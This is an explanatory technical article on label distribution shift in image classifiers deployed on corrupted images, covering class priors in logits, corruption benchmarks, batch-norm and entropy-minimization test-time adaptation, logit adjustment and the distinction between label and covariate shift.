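# Label distribution shift in image classifiers deployed on corrupted images

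## Background: image corruption, class frequencies and adaptation at test time

Label distribution shift, or label shift, is a change in how often each class occurs between an image classifier's training data and the images it classifies in deployment. An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as animal species or types of machine part. During training it learns what each class looks like and roughly how common each class is. Images in deployment may also be blurred or noisy. This corruption causes different errors from label shift, and some of the usual remedies for it make the errors from label shift worse.

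Both changes can easily affect a camera trap, a camera that ecologists leave at a fixed spot to photograph passing animals. Suppose its classifier is trained to recognise fifty species. Dirt on the lens blurs every picture, and for three weeks almost all the animals that pass are deer and foxes. *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, by Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues, describes camera traps that photograph only a few of their trained species for days or weeks. It also describes production-line inspection, where a model trained on many types of object may be shown only the few on the current production schedule. The blur lasts too. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, by Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), points out that dirt on an inspection camera affects a long run of pictures.

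Field data support the example's uneven class mix. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, assembled images from 546 camera traps, each with at least six months of pictures. On average, the two most common classes made up about 71% of a trap's images. The mix also changed over time. For each trap, they compared consecutive intervals of about a month and summed the absolute changes in class shares. The sum averaged 0.77 in one trap, meaning that about 39% of the images would have to change class to turn one interval's mix into the next, and 0.12 in a steadier trap. The study covers changes in light, weather and vegetation but not blur, so it supports only the part of the example about class frequencies.

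Cleaning the lens would remove the blur, but the stream would still consist of deer and foxes, and the classifier would still retain whatever it learned about class frequencies in training. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a classifier on sharp images whose class frequencies differed from those in training. It confused airplanes with ships and cats with dogs, in much the same pattern as when they added noise, blur or snow. These confusions can therefore appear without corruption, though not necessarily in every classifier, because this one was running batch-norm adaptation (explained below), a common remedy for corruption at the time.

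### What a classifier outputs

For each picture, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as the classifier's probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. With logits of 2.0 for deer, 1.0 for fox and 0.1 for badger, the probabilities come to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here deer. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding the same amount to all three changes nothing, while adding 1.5 to the fox score alone makes fox the prediction.

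The class prior is the share of each class in a dataset or stream. An outdated prior can distort predictions even when the classifier recognises each class as well as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. It is trained on data from August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but in January it flags 5% of patients. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a model trained on data in which pneumonia is very rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases.

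### Label shift, covariate shift and joint shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its class. Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but the appearance of each class, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. For example, deer may become more common while pictures of deer look the same as before. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but the relation of label to input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. Papers on adapting classifiers in deployment use "covariate shift" loosely for blur, noise and other image corruption, though corruption does not always fit the strict definition. Under joint shift, image corruption and changed class frequencies occur together.

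Most research on adaptation has dealt only with changed inputs, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024). Real shifts are often compound, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes. Whatever changes how images look often also changes what they show. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that buildings are more common in city scenes and trees in forest scenes. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) lists similar cases for camera traps in African forests: a trap near a canopy opening catches tree-dwelling primates, one on a riverbank catches more birds, and one at the edge of a park catches livestock.

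### Corruption benchmarks

Field images don't come with a measured amount of blur, so researchers add the damage themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by running 15 kinds of corruption over the validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

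- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the same image set. The labels stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C in the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. All three sets are for testing only. Researchers are supposed to train on other images so that the corruptions are new to the model.

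| Benchmark | Classes | Images in each damaged copy | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |

Every class has the same number of test images (last column), so standard scores on these benchmarks measure the effect of corruption with almost no change in class frequencies. To study corruption and label shift together, researchers have to make the class sizes unequal themselves.

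Corruption alone greatly reduces accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard image network, labels about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, but Schneider and colleagues measured 39% on ImageNet-C. Newer kinds of model are also affected. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it to short text descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% on ImageNet to 25.5% on ImageNet-C, and the best of 23 adaptation methods raised it only to 30.9%.

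### Batch normalization

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Inside a network, each layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. A channel might respond to edges, say, or to a patch of fur. The normalization layer puts every channel on a common scale. For an activation $x$ in channel $c$ it computes

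$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad h = \gamma_c \hat{x} + \beta_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ in training along with its other weights.

During training, the layer takes the mean and variance from the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. If a batch holds $N$ images and each feature map has height $H$ and width $W$, the mean is an average over all $N \times H \times W$ values in the channel. In deployment, the layer usually uses a fixed mean and variance stored from the training data. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the prediction for an image to depend only on that image, not on the other images in its batch.

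Stored statistics go wrong when corruption changes the activations. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so that an activation of 6 normalizes to 1. Blur then weakens the channel: its mean drops to 2, its standard deviation to 1, and the same patch of fur now gives 3. With the stored statistics this normalizes to −0.5, and the later layers receive a weak signal where they should receive a strong one. With the mean and variance of the blurred images it normalizes to 1, as before. ($\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ play no part in this example.)

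### Adaptation at test time

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model during deployment using only the unlabelled test images. Its baseline is the frozen classifier, which is the same model left unchanged. Two operations recur in most of the methods relevant to label shift.

Batch-norm adaptation replaces the stored means and variances in the normalization layers with those of the current test batch. It changes no learned weights. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a one-line code change.

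Entropy minimization updates the model to make its predictions more confident by lowering their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The best-known version, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), combines batch-norm adaptation with small gradient steps on only the scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

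On the standard benchmarks both work well. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200 images. Their mean accuracies, in per cent, at three of the five severities were:

| Severity | Frozen classifier | Batch-norm adaptation | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
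| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the new statistics, and TENT's gradient steps add one or two points. Each method did worse than the frozen classifier in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast that had hardly affected the frozen classifier.

These gains depend on what a batch contains. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed different corruptions and severities, batch-norm adaptation cut the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one mean and one variance can't correct for fifteen kinds of corruption at once. Nado and colleagues also found weaker results under more natural kinds of shift. The dirty camera trap looks like a good candidate for adaptation, since every picture in the batch has the same blur. But the pictures also show the same two animals, and the balanced benchmarks don't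 test how adaptation performs in that case.

### Three sources of error

A classifier learns a prior from the class frequencies in its training data, and this prior can cause errors before any adaptation takes place. A model trained mostly on deer favours deer in doubtful cases. Park and colleagues stress that this bias follows the training frequencies, whatever the test frequencies are. Training on equal numbers of every class removes the bias, but the prior may still not match the test data. If a model is trained this way on 50 species and the test stream contains only deer and foxes, its prior still gives all 50 species equal probability.

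Batch-norm adaptation adds a different error, because a batch's statistics depend on what the images show as well as how blurred they are. If a channel responds to antlers and nearly every image shows a stag, the channel's mean is high, and subtracting it removes part of the evidence for deer. This can happen even when the training set is balanced. Jang and Chung trained their model on classes of equal size, and the most common test classes lost the most accuracy. Models without batch normalization avoid this error. They include most vision transformers, which normalize each image separately.

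Entropy minimization adds a third kind of error, because the model learns from its own predictions with no labels to correct them. If those predictions already favour one class, making them more confident strengthens the bias. The bias may come from skewed training data, as in the case Park and colleagues study, or from a stream in which a few classes dominate, as in the experiments of Weerasinghe and colleagues. Batch statistics are replaced with the next batch, but changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay in the model and build up. The errors can also differ in direction, since lopsided batch statistics tend to push predictions for deer pictures towards other species, while long adaptation on a stream of deer pulls predictions for other species towards deer. After such a stream, the model is more likely to misclassify a badger.

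## How training class frequencies enter a classifier's decisions

An image classifier learns a class prior by minimizing its training loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 murky dusk pictures that the network can't tell apart, 900 of deer and 100 of foxes. The network has to give them all the same probabilities, and its average loss on them is lowest at 0.9 for deer and 0.1 for fox. If deer and foxes are equally likely to look like this at dusk, those nine-to-one odds come entirely from the relative numbers of deer and fox pictures in the training set.

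### The prior inside the score

Write $p_s$ for probabilities in the training data (the source) and $p_t$ for probabilities in the test data. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for an image $x$ approaches $p_s(y|x)$, the probability of class $y$ given that image under the training mix. Bayes' rule splits this into parts:

$$p_s(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p_s(y)}{p_s(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, and softmax ignores anything added equally to all logits. Taking logarithms therefore gives, for the logit of class $y$,

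$$z_y(x) = \log p(x|y) + \log p_s(y) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ does not depend on the class. The first term is the evidence in the image and the second is the log training prior. A class with half the training images gets −0.69 from the second term, and a class with 1% gets −4.61. To win against the common class, an image of the rare one has to be more than 50 times as probable under its own class as under the other.

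This derivation applies to the network's outputs and does not tie the prior to any particular weights. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) also describes the classifier's weights as correlated with the training prior, but that seems to depend on how the network is trained. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with two optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights. Common classes ended up with larger weights under SGD with momentum, but this relation vanished or reversed under Adam, although both networks made about as many errors.

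Under label shift $p(x|y)$ stays the same, so Bayes' rule for the test data differs only in the prior and the denominator. Dividing one version by the other removes $p(x|y)$ and leaves the prior-correction formula:

$$p_t(y|x) = \frac{p_s(y|x)\,\dfrac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}}{\sum_j p_s(j|x)\,\dfrac{p_t(j)}{p_s(j)}}$$

The formula multiplies each class's output probability by the ratio of the class's new share of the data to its share in training, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker already called the formula well known in their 2002 paper, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

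Suppose the classifier that gave a picture probabilities of 0.66 for deer, 0.24 for fox and 0.10 for badger was trained on 60% deer, 30% fox and 10% badger, and the camera's pictures are now 30% deer, 60% fox and 10% badger. The ratios of new to training frequency are 0.5, 2 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 0.33, 0.48 and 0.10, which rescale to about 0.36, 0.53 and 0.11, so the prediction changes from deer to fox. Wei, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, apply the same correction to the logits by adding $\log(p_t(y)/p_s(y))$ to each. In this example, that lowers the deer logit by 0.69, raises the fox logit by 0.69 and leaves the badger logit unchanged.

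A class with a test share of zero gets an infinite penalty, so the corrected classifier can never predict it. This is right if the class is truly absent, but a serious mistake if the zero is only an estimate.

### How the prior moves the decision boundary

The effect is easiest to see when the input is a single measurement instead of an image. In this example, measurements from class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean +1, and those from class −1 follow one with mean −1, both with unit variance. Class +1 makes up 10% of the training examples, and class −1 makes up 90%.

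The likelihood ratio, $p(x|{+1})/p(x|{-1})$, is $e^{2x}$. The most accurate rule predicts +1 when this ratio exceeds the ratio of the priors, 0.9/0.1 = 9, or equivalently when $x$ is above $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 9 \approx 1.10$. This boundary lies beyond the centre of the rare class, so the rule misclassifies slightly more than half of that class. Recall, the fraction of a class that the classifier labels correctly, is about 46% for class +1 and 98% for class −1. Overall accuracy is still 93% because nine in ten examples come from class −1.

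If the class shares swap, so that class +1 makes up 90% of the test data, the old boundary gives an accuracy of about 51%. The correct threshold for the likelihood ratio is now 1/9, which moves the boundary to −1.10 and restores accuracy to 93%. The likelihood ratio does not contain the prior, so a change in class shares requires only a new threshold. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) builds a method on this property.

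The table gives accuracy for three boundaries and three test mixes, all in per cent. "Shares" means class +1 first, then class −1.

| Boundary | Shares it suits | Recall of +1 | Recall of −1 | Accuracy at 10/90 | Accuracy at 50/50 | Accuracy at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 10/90 | 46.1 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 72.1 | 51.3 |
| 0 | 50/50 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| −1.10 | 90/10 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 93.0 |

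Menon and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version in which one class made up 5% of the 10,000 training points. They measured balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. In theory, the boundary suited to the training class frequencies has a balanced error of about 18%, against 8% for the boundary that treats the classes equally. In 100 trials, training with a loss that removes the effect of the class prior came close to 8%.

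### Accuracy as a weighted sum of recalls

Every accuracy in the table is the sum over classes of test share times recall:

$$A_t = \sum_y p_t(y)\, r_y$$

The recall $r_y$ is the probability that an image drawn from $p(x|y)$ lands in the region where the classifier predicts $y$. Pure label shift changes the weights $p_t(y)$ but not $p(x|y)$, and a frozen classifier's regions stay fixed, so the recalls and all other entries of the confusion matrix stay the same.

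A frozen classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when the class mix changes, even if its recall within each group of classes changes little. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested a frozen ensemble of three networks on ImageNet photographs under different class mixes. Accuracy was 65.5% when the classes common in training were also common in the test set, and 49.8% when the frequency order was reversed. Recall changed much less, from 65.6% to 69.1% for classes with more than 100 training images, from 55.7% to 57.0% for those with 20 to 100, and from 44.1% to 42.9% for those with fewer than 20. These small changes presumably come from reweighting classes within each group and from the small number of test images in some classes.

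Label shift can thus lower overall accuracy just by changing how much each class counts, even if the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same. In the example above, keeping the boundary at 1.10 when the mix changes from 10/90 to 50/50 lowers accuracy by 20.9 points, from 93.0% to 72.1%. The prior-correction formula recovers 12.0 of those points. No classifier can recover the other 8.9, because the highest possible accuracy on an even mix of these two classes is 84.1%. A lopsided mix is easier because guessing the more common class in doubtful cases is usually right.

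If a classifier trained on balanced classes has about the same recall $r$ on every class, the class shares drop out of the sum and its accuracy is about $r$ for every test mix. However, it misses the extra accuracy it could gain by using a lopsided prior, which is 8.9 points at 90/10 in the example.

That loss is fairly large because the two classes overlap so much. With the centres farther apart, at +2 and −2, the balanced boundary is 97.7% accurate on any mix, and the best boundary for a 90/10 mix is 98.8% accurate on that mix. The gap is smaller because the prior matters only for doubtful cases, and few cases are doubtful when the classes are this far apart.

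Saerens and colleagues found a loss between these two values. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes, then tested it with the share of one class ranging from 10% to 90%. Uncorrected accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. Applying the formula with the true shares added 3.9 points at one end, 3.5 at the other and nothing in the middle. The uncorrected accuracies at the two ends imply recalls of roughly 88% and 90%, which is why the mix made so little difference to uncorrected accuracy. With many classes, the missed gain could be larger. If the evenly trained fifty-species classifier is shown only deer and foxes, applying the formula with the true shares could rule out the other 48 species.

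Overlap between classes also matters on medical images. In *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025) studied cells from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. They scored how well the network separated cell types by comparing the similarity of its internal features within a type and across types. This separation score predicted performance much better than the size of the mismatch between training and true class shares did. Only poorly separated types needed the correction. However, the score was weak at identifying which individual cases needed correcting, with an AUC of 0.61, where chance is 0.5.

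### Which wrong class the classifier picks

The prior does not spread its errors evenly over the common classes. Leaving other classes aside, a classifier labels an image of class $y$ as class $j$ when

$$\log \frac{p(x|y)}{p(x|j)} < \log \frac{p_s(j)}{p_s(y)}$$

The left side is the evidence for the true class over the wrong one. The right side is the advantage the wrong class gets from being more common. If $j$ had 100 times as many training images as the true class, that advantage would be 4.6. A clear picture of a truck may favour "truck" over "frog" by far more than that, so the classifier would still choose "truck" even if frogs were 100 times as common in training. The evidence for "truck" over "automobile" may be only 2 or 3, so the same difference in frequency would make the classifier choose "automobile". This kind of error requires two classes that look similar and differ greatly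 in frequency.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates the pattern with a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of 400 cats, 400 dogs, 400 automobiles and 90 trucks. The test set had 150 images of each class. The network labelled 103 of the trucks as automobiles, 21 as cats, 13 as dogs and 13 as trucks. It labelled two automobiles as trucks and 134 correctly. Similarity alone also causes errors. The network labelled 68 cats as dogs and 60 correctly, although it was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs.

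The prior probably explains only part of the truck errors. A ratio of 400 to 90 training examples shifts the log-odds by only about 1.5, which should change the prediction only for trucks that were already near the decision boundary. The large number of misclassified trucks suggests that the network also learned poor features for trucks from only 90 examples. Both problems produce the same confusions, but the prior-correction formula can fix only the errors caused by the prior.

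Larger sets show similar confusions. Researchers often use long-tailed training sets, in which a few classes have many images and many classes have few. On a long-tailed CIFAR-10, *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022) reports that rare man-made objects were mistaken mostly for common man-made objects, and rare animals for common animals. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, *Mix from Failure* (2024) reports that the classifier assigned fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images to the 20 rarest classes, although 2,000 belonged to them. The errors were also concentrated on particular pairs of classes. With balanced training, fewer than 20 of any class's 100 test images were mistaken for any one other class. When the most common class had 200 times as many training images as the rarest, more than 50 of one class's test images were mistaken for a single other class.

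### Taking the prior out: logit adjustment and balanced softmax

If the log prior is a term in the score, it can be removed. Menon and colleagues describe two forms of logit adjustment that do this: one subtracts the log prior from the logits after training, and the other adds it to the logits in the training loss.

After training, one subtracts the log prior from the scores of an ordinary classifier and predicts

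$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ z_y(x) - \tau \log p_s(y) \right]$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength. The logarithm of a share is negative, so subtracting it raises every score, and it raises rare classes most: by 4.61 for a class with 1% of the training images, against 0.69 for one with 50%. At $\tau = 1$ this is the prior-correction formula for a test set with equal shares. In the two-class example it moves the boundary from 1.10 to 0.

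During training, one adds the log prior to the scores inside the loss:

$$\ell(y, x) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y(x) + \tau \log p_s(y)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x) + \tau \log p_s(j)}}$$

This puts the 1% class at a disadvantage of 3.9 against the 50% class during training. To get a low loss on the rare class, the network has to raise that class's raw score by the same amount. Prediction uses the raw scores with nothing added, so the rare class keeps its higher score without the disadvantage. The added term supplies the prior during training, so the raw score $z_y$ represents only the evidence.

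Balanced softmax is this second form with $\tau = 1$. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, published it in the same month as Menon and colleagues' paper and wrote it with $n_j$, the number of training images in class $j$:

$$\hat{\phi}_j = \frac{n_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_i n_i e^{z_i}}$$

Multiplying the exponential for class $j$ by $n_j$, the number of training images in that class, is the same as adding $\log n_j to its logit. The total number of images cancels between the softmax's numerator and denominator. Only the training loss uses this weighted softmax, and the model uses ordinary softmax at test time.

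Menon and colleagues compared both forms with ordinary training. The figures are balanced errors in per cent, with $\tau = 1$. The iNaturalist dataset contains photographs of plants and animals.

| Training set | Ordinary training | Subtract after training | Add in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
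| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

Adjusting the loss works slightly better on all four datasets, but the subtraction gets most of the benefit and can be applied to an existing model without retraining. The subtraction needs accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident, so Menon and colleagues allow other values of $\tau$. The best value cut the CIFAR-10 error further, from 22.6% to 19.1%, but made almost no difference on the other three datasets.

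The two forms should not be combined. A model trained with the adjusted loss has no log prior left in its scores, so subtracting the log prior again overcorrects. In the two-class example, the extra subtraction would move the boundary past 0 to −1.10, as if the rare class made up 90% of the data, and reduce recall of the common class to 46%. Ren and colleagues describe the related mistake of using balanced softmax while also training on equal numbers of images from each class. In their analysis of a nearly trained model, the weight of class $j$ is then proportional to $1/n_j^2$ instead of $1/n_j$, and rare classes dominate the training.

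When the test shares are uneven, the $p_s(y)$ in the correction formula also has to match the prior reflected in the classifier's scores. That prior is roughly the training shares for an ordinary classifier, but it is uniform for one trained with balanced softmax, so the right adjustment in that case is to add only $\log p_t(y)$.

A network can learn a prior that differs from the class counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that subtracting log frequencies can be suboptimal for this reason, and instead computes the prior from the model's own predicted probabilities. Wei and colleagues found a bias in the other direction, with models trained with class-balanced losses tending to be overconfident about tail classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the assumption that $p(x|y)$ is the same in training and testing. A handful of training images may represent a tail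 class so poorly that this assumption fails in practice, even if the class itself has not changed.

### Long-tailed training tested on clean images

Several papers test models trained on long-tailed data on a range of class mixes, not just equal shares. A forward test set keeps the classes in the same order of frequency as in training, while a reversed set flips that order, so the rarest training classes become the most common. The imbalance ratio is the frequency of the most common class divided by that of the rarest.

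Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VICAL*, report the most recent such test. Their model averages three networks, each trained with a balanced objective and to give stable predictions when an image is distorted or shrunk. They trained one version on CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, and another on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. They tested each version as trained, and again after giving it the true class shares of the test set. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with older results from Zhang and colleagues for single networks with plain and balanced softmax. The forward and reversed test sets have an imbalance ratio of 50.

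| Model | CIFAR-100-LT: forward | Uniform | Reversed | ImageNet-LT: forward | Uniform | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax (2021) | 63.3 | 41.4 | 17.5 | 66.1 | 48.0 | 27.6 |
| Balanced softmax (2021) | 57.8 | 46.1 | 33.7 | 63.2 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| VICAL (2026) | 73.3 | 59.7 | 43.6 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 51.3 |
| VICAL with true test shares | 75.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 | 74.7 | 62.9 | 59.7 |

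The 2021 rows isolate the effect of the training prior. On CIFAR-100-LT, plain softmax is 5.5 points better when the test class mix resembles the training mix, but 16.2 points worse when the mix is reversed. The comparison between 2021 and 2026 is weaker evidence about the prior, because Zhu and colleagues also used three networks and stronger image augmentation.

Even the 2026 model loses 29.7 points of accuracy between the forward and reversed CIFAR-100 sets, although its training was meant to remove the prior. A balanced objective takes the prior out of the scores but doesn't make the recalls equal. On the uniform test set, the model recognised 76.0% of images from classes with more than 100 training images and 39.2% from classes with fewer than 20. Accuracy falls because reversing the class mix gives more weight in the accuracy formula to the classes the model recognises worst.

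Knowing the true class shares helps most where the shift is largest, adding 12.0 points on the reversed CIFAR-100 set and 8.4 on the reversed ImageNet set. But correction recovers less of the lost accuracy on real images than in the two-class example, where it restored the full 93%. Even with the true shares, the 2026 model scores 20.2 points lower on the reversed CIFAR-100 set than on the forward one. The correction in the two-class example started from exact probabilities, whereas here the classes that dominate the reversed set have the fewest training images.

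For mild shifts, correcting for the test shares can slightly lower accuracy even when the shares are known. On forward CIFAR-100 sets with imbalance ratios of 2 and 5, the 2026 model scored 0.2 and 0.4 points lower with the correction. Wei and colleagues' upper bound on the error left after correction helps explain both results. One part of the bound depends on how wrong the assumed test shares are. It is zero here because the shares were exact, but in deployment they have to be estimated from unlabelled images. The other part depends on how wrong the network's probabilities are, with each class weighted by $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. If a class grows from 1% of the training images to 20% of the test images, errors in its probabilities get a weight of 20.

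## Label shift compared with covariate shift

The ratio $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ is the right correction only if each class looks the same in deployment as in training. Blur and noise break that condition. The change they cause is usually called covariate shift, which is defined by a different assumption and needs a different correction.

### Two ways to factor one distribution

Labelled images are a sample from a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over images and classes. It factors in two ways:

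$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

The joint distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ can always be factored as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(x, y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Covariate shift is the assumption that only $p(x)$ changes in the first factorization, and label shift is the assumption that only $p(y)$ changes in the second.

Each assumption leads to its own way of reusing labelled training data. The average loss $\ell$ on test data equals a weighted average over training data, where the weight of each example is its test probability divided by its training probability:

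$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

The ratio of the target joint density to the source joint density reduces to a weight for each image under covariate shift, because $p(y|x)$ cancels, and to a weight for each class under label shift, because $p(x|y)$ cancels.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | $p(x)$ | $p(y)$, and through it $p(x)$ |
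| Stays fixed | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ |
| Weight on a training example | $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ | $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ |
| Condition for finite weights | Training covers every kind of test image | Training covers every test class |
| Ideal output for a given image | Unchanged | Changes with the class prior |

Correcting for label shift in a fifty-species classifier requires fifty weights, while correcting for covariate shift requires a weight for every possible image. However, images are available from both training and deployment, while labels are available only from training. Lipton and colleagues suggest that this may be why label shift has been studied less.

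The last row of the table matters most in practice. A classifier that has learned $p(y|x)$ perfectly for every possible image needs no correction under covariate shift. But real classifiers learn from limited data, and *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) warns that training may favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common and badly where test inputs are common. Weighting the training images helps with this problem. Under label shift, even a perfect classifier becomes wrong, because the correct probabilities for the same image have changed.

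### The class as the cause of the image

Which factor is likely to stay fixed depends on how the data are generated. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, so the class causes the image. The way people draw a 7 has no reason to change just because 7s become more common, so $p(x|y)$ is plausibly stable, while $p(y|x)$ has to change whenever $p(y)$ does.

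A deer in front of a camera trap causes the picture of the deer, so the label causes the input. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives credit-card fraud as an example where the inputs cause the label, because a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The paper reserves "covariate shift" for problems of this kind, and "prior probability shift", another name for label shift, for problems in which the label causes the inputs. By those definitions, a camera trap can't have covariate shift. Few papers have been so strict. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected earlier definitions of covariate shift and found one that required $p(y|x)$ to change and others that required it to stay the same.

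The causal argument supports label shift only if nothing else changes along with the class frequencies. In winter, a camera trap may photograph more foxes, and those foxes may have thicker coats and appear against snow. The animal still causes the picture, but the season changes both $p(y)$ and $p(x|y)$.

### Where image corruption fits

Corruption breaks the label-shift assumption even if the class frequencies stay the same. Let $u$ be a clean image and $k(x|u)$ the probability that corruption turns it into $x$. Then each class has a new distribution of images:

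$$p_t(x|y) = \int k(x|u)\,p_s(u|y)\,du$$

The same dirty lens affects deer, foxes and badgers, so $p(x|y)$ changes for all of them.

Whether corruption is covariate shift is less clear. Schneider and colleagues define covariate shift strictly, with $p(y|x)$ fixed, and apply the term to ImageNet-C. This is reasonable for mild corruption, since a fox is still recognisable in a slightly blurred photograph. Strong corruption can also change $p(y|x)$, because it makes images that differed look alike.

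In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the two classes have means of +1 and −1 and unit variance. If they are equally common, a measurement of 1 belongs to class +1 with probability 0.88. If noise then raises the variance of both classes to 4, more measurements from class −1 land near 1, and the probability falls to 0.62. The class frequencies have not changed, but the distribution of measurements within each class and the probability of each class given a measurement both have, so this is neither label shift nor strict covariate shift.

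Noise also gives the class prior more influence. When class +1 makes up 10% of the data, the best boundary is 1.10 for clean measurements but 4.39 for noisy ones, because noise makes each measurement weaker evidence. A classifier trained on clean data still adds $2x$ to the log-odds for a measurement of $x$, although the correct amount under noise is $x/2$, and giving it the true class shares would not correct this error.

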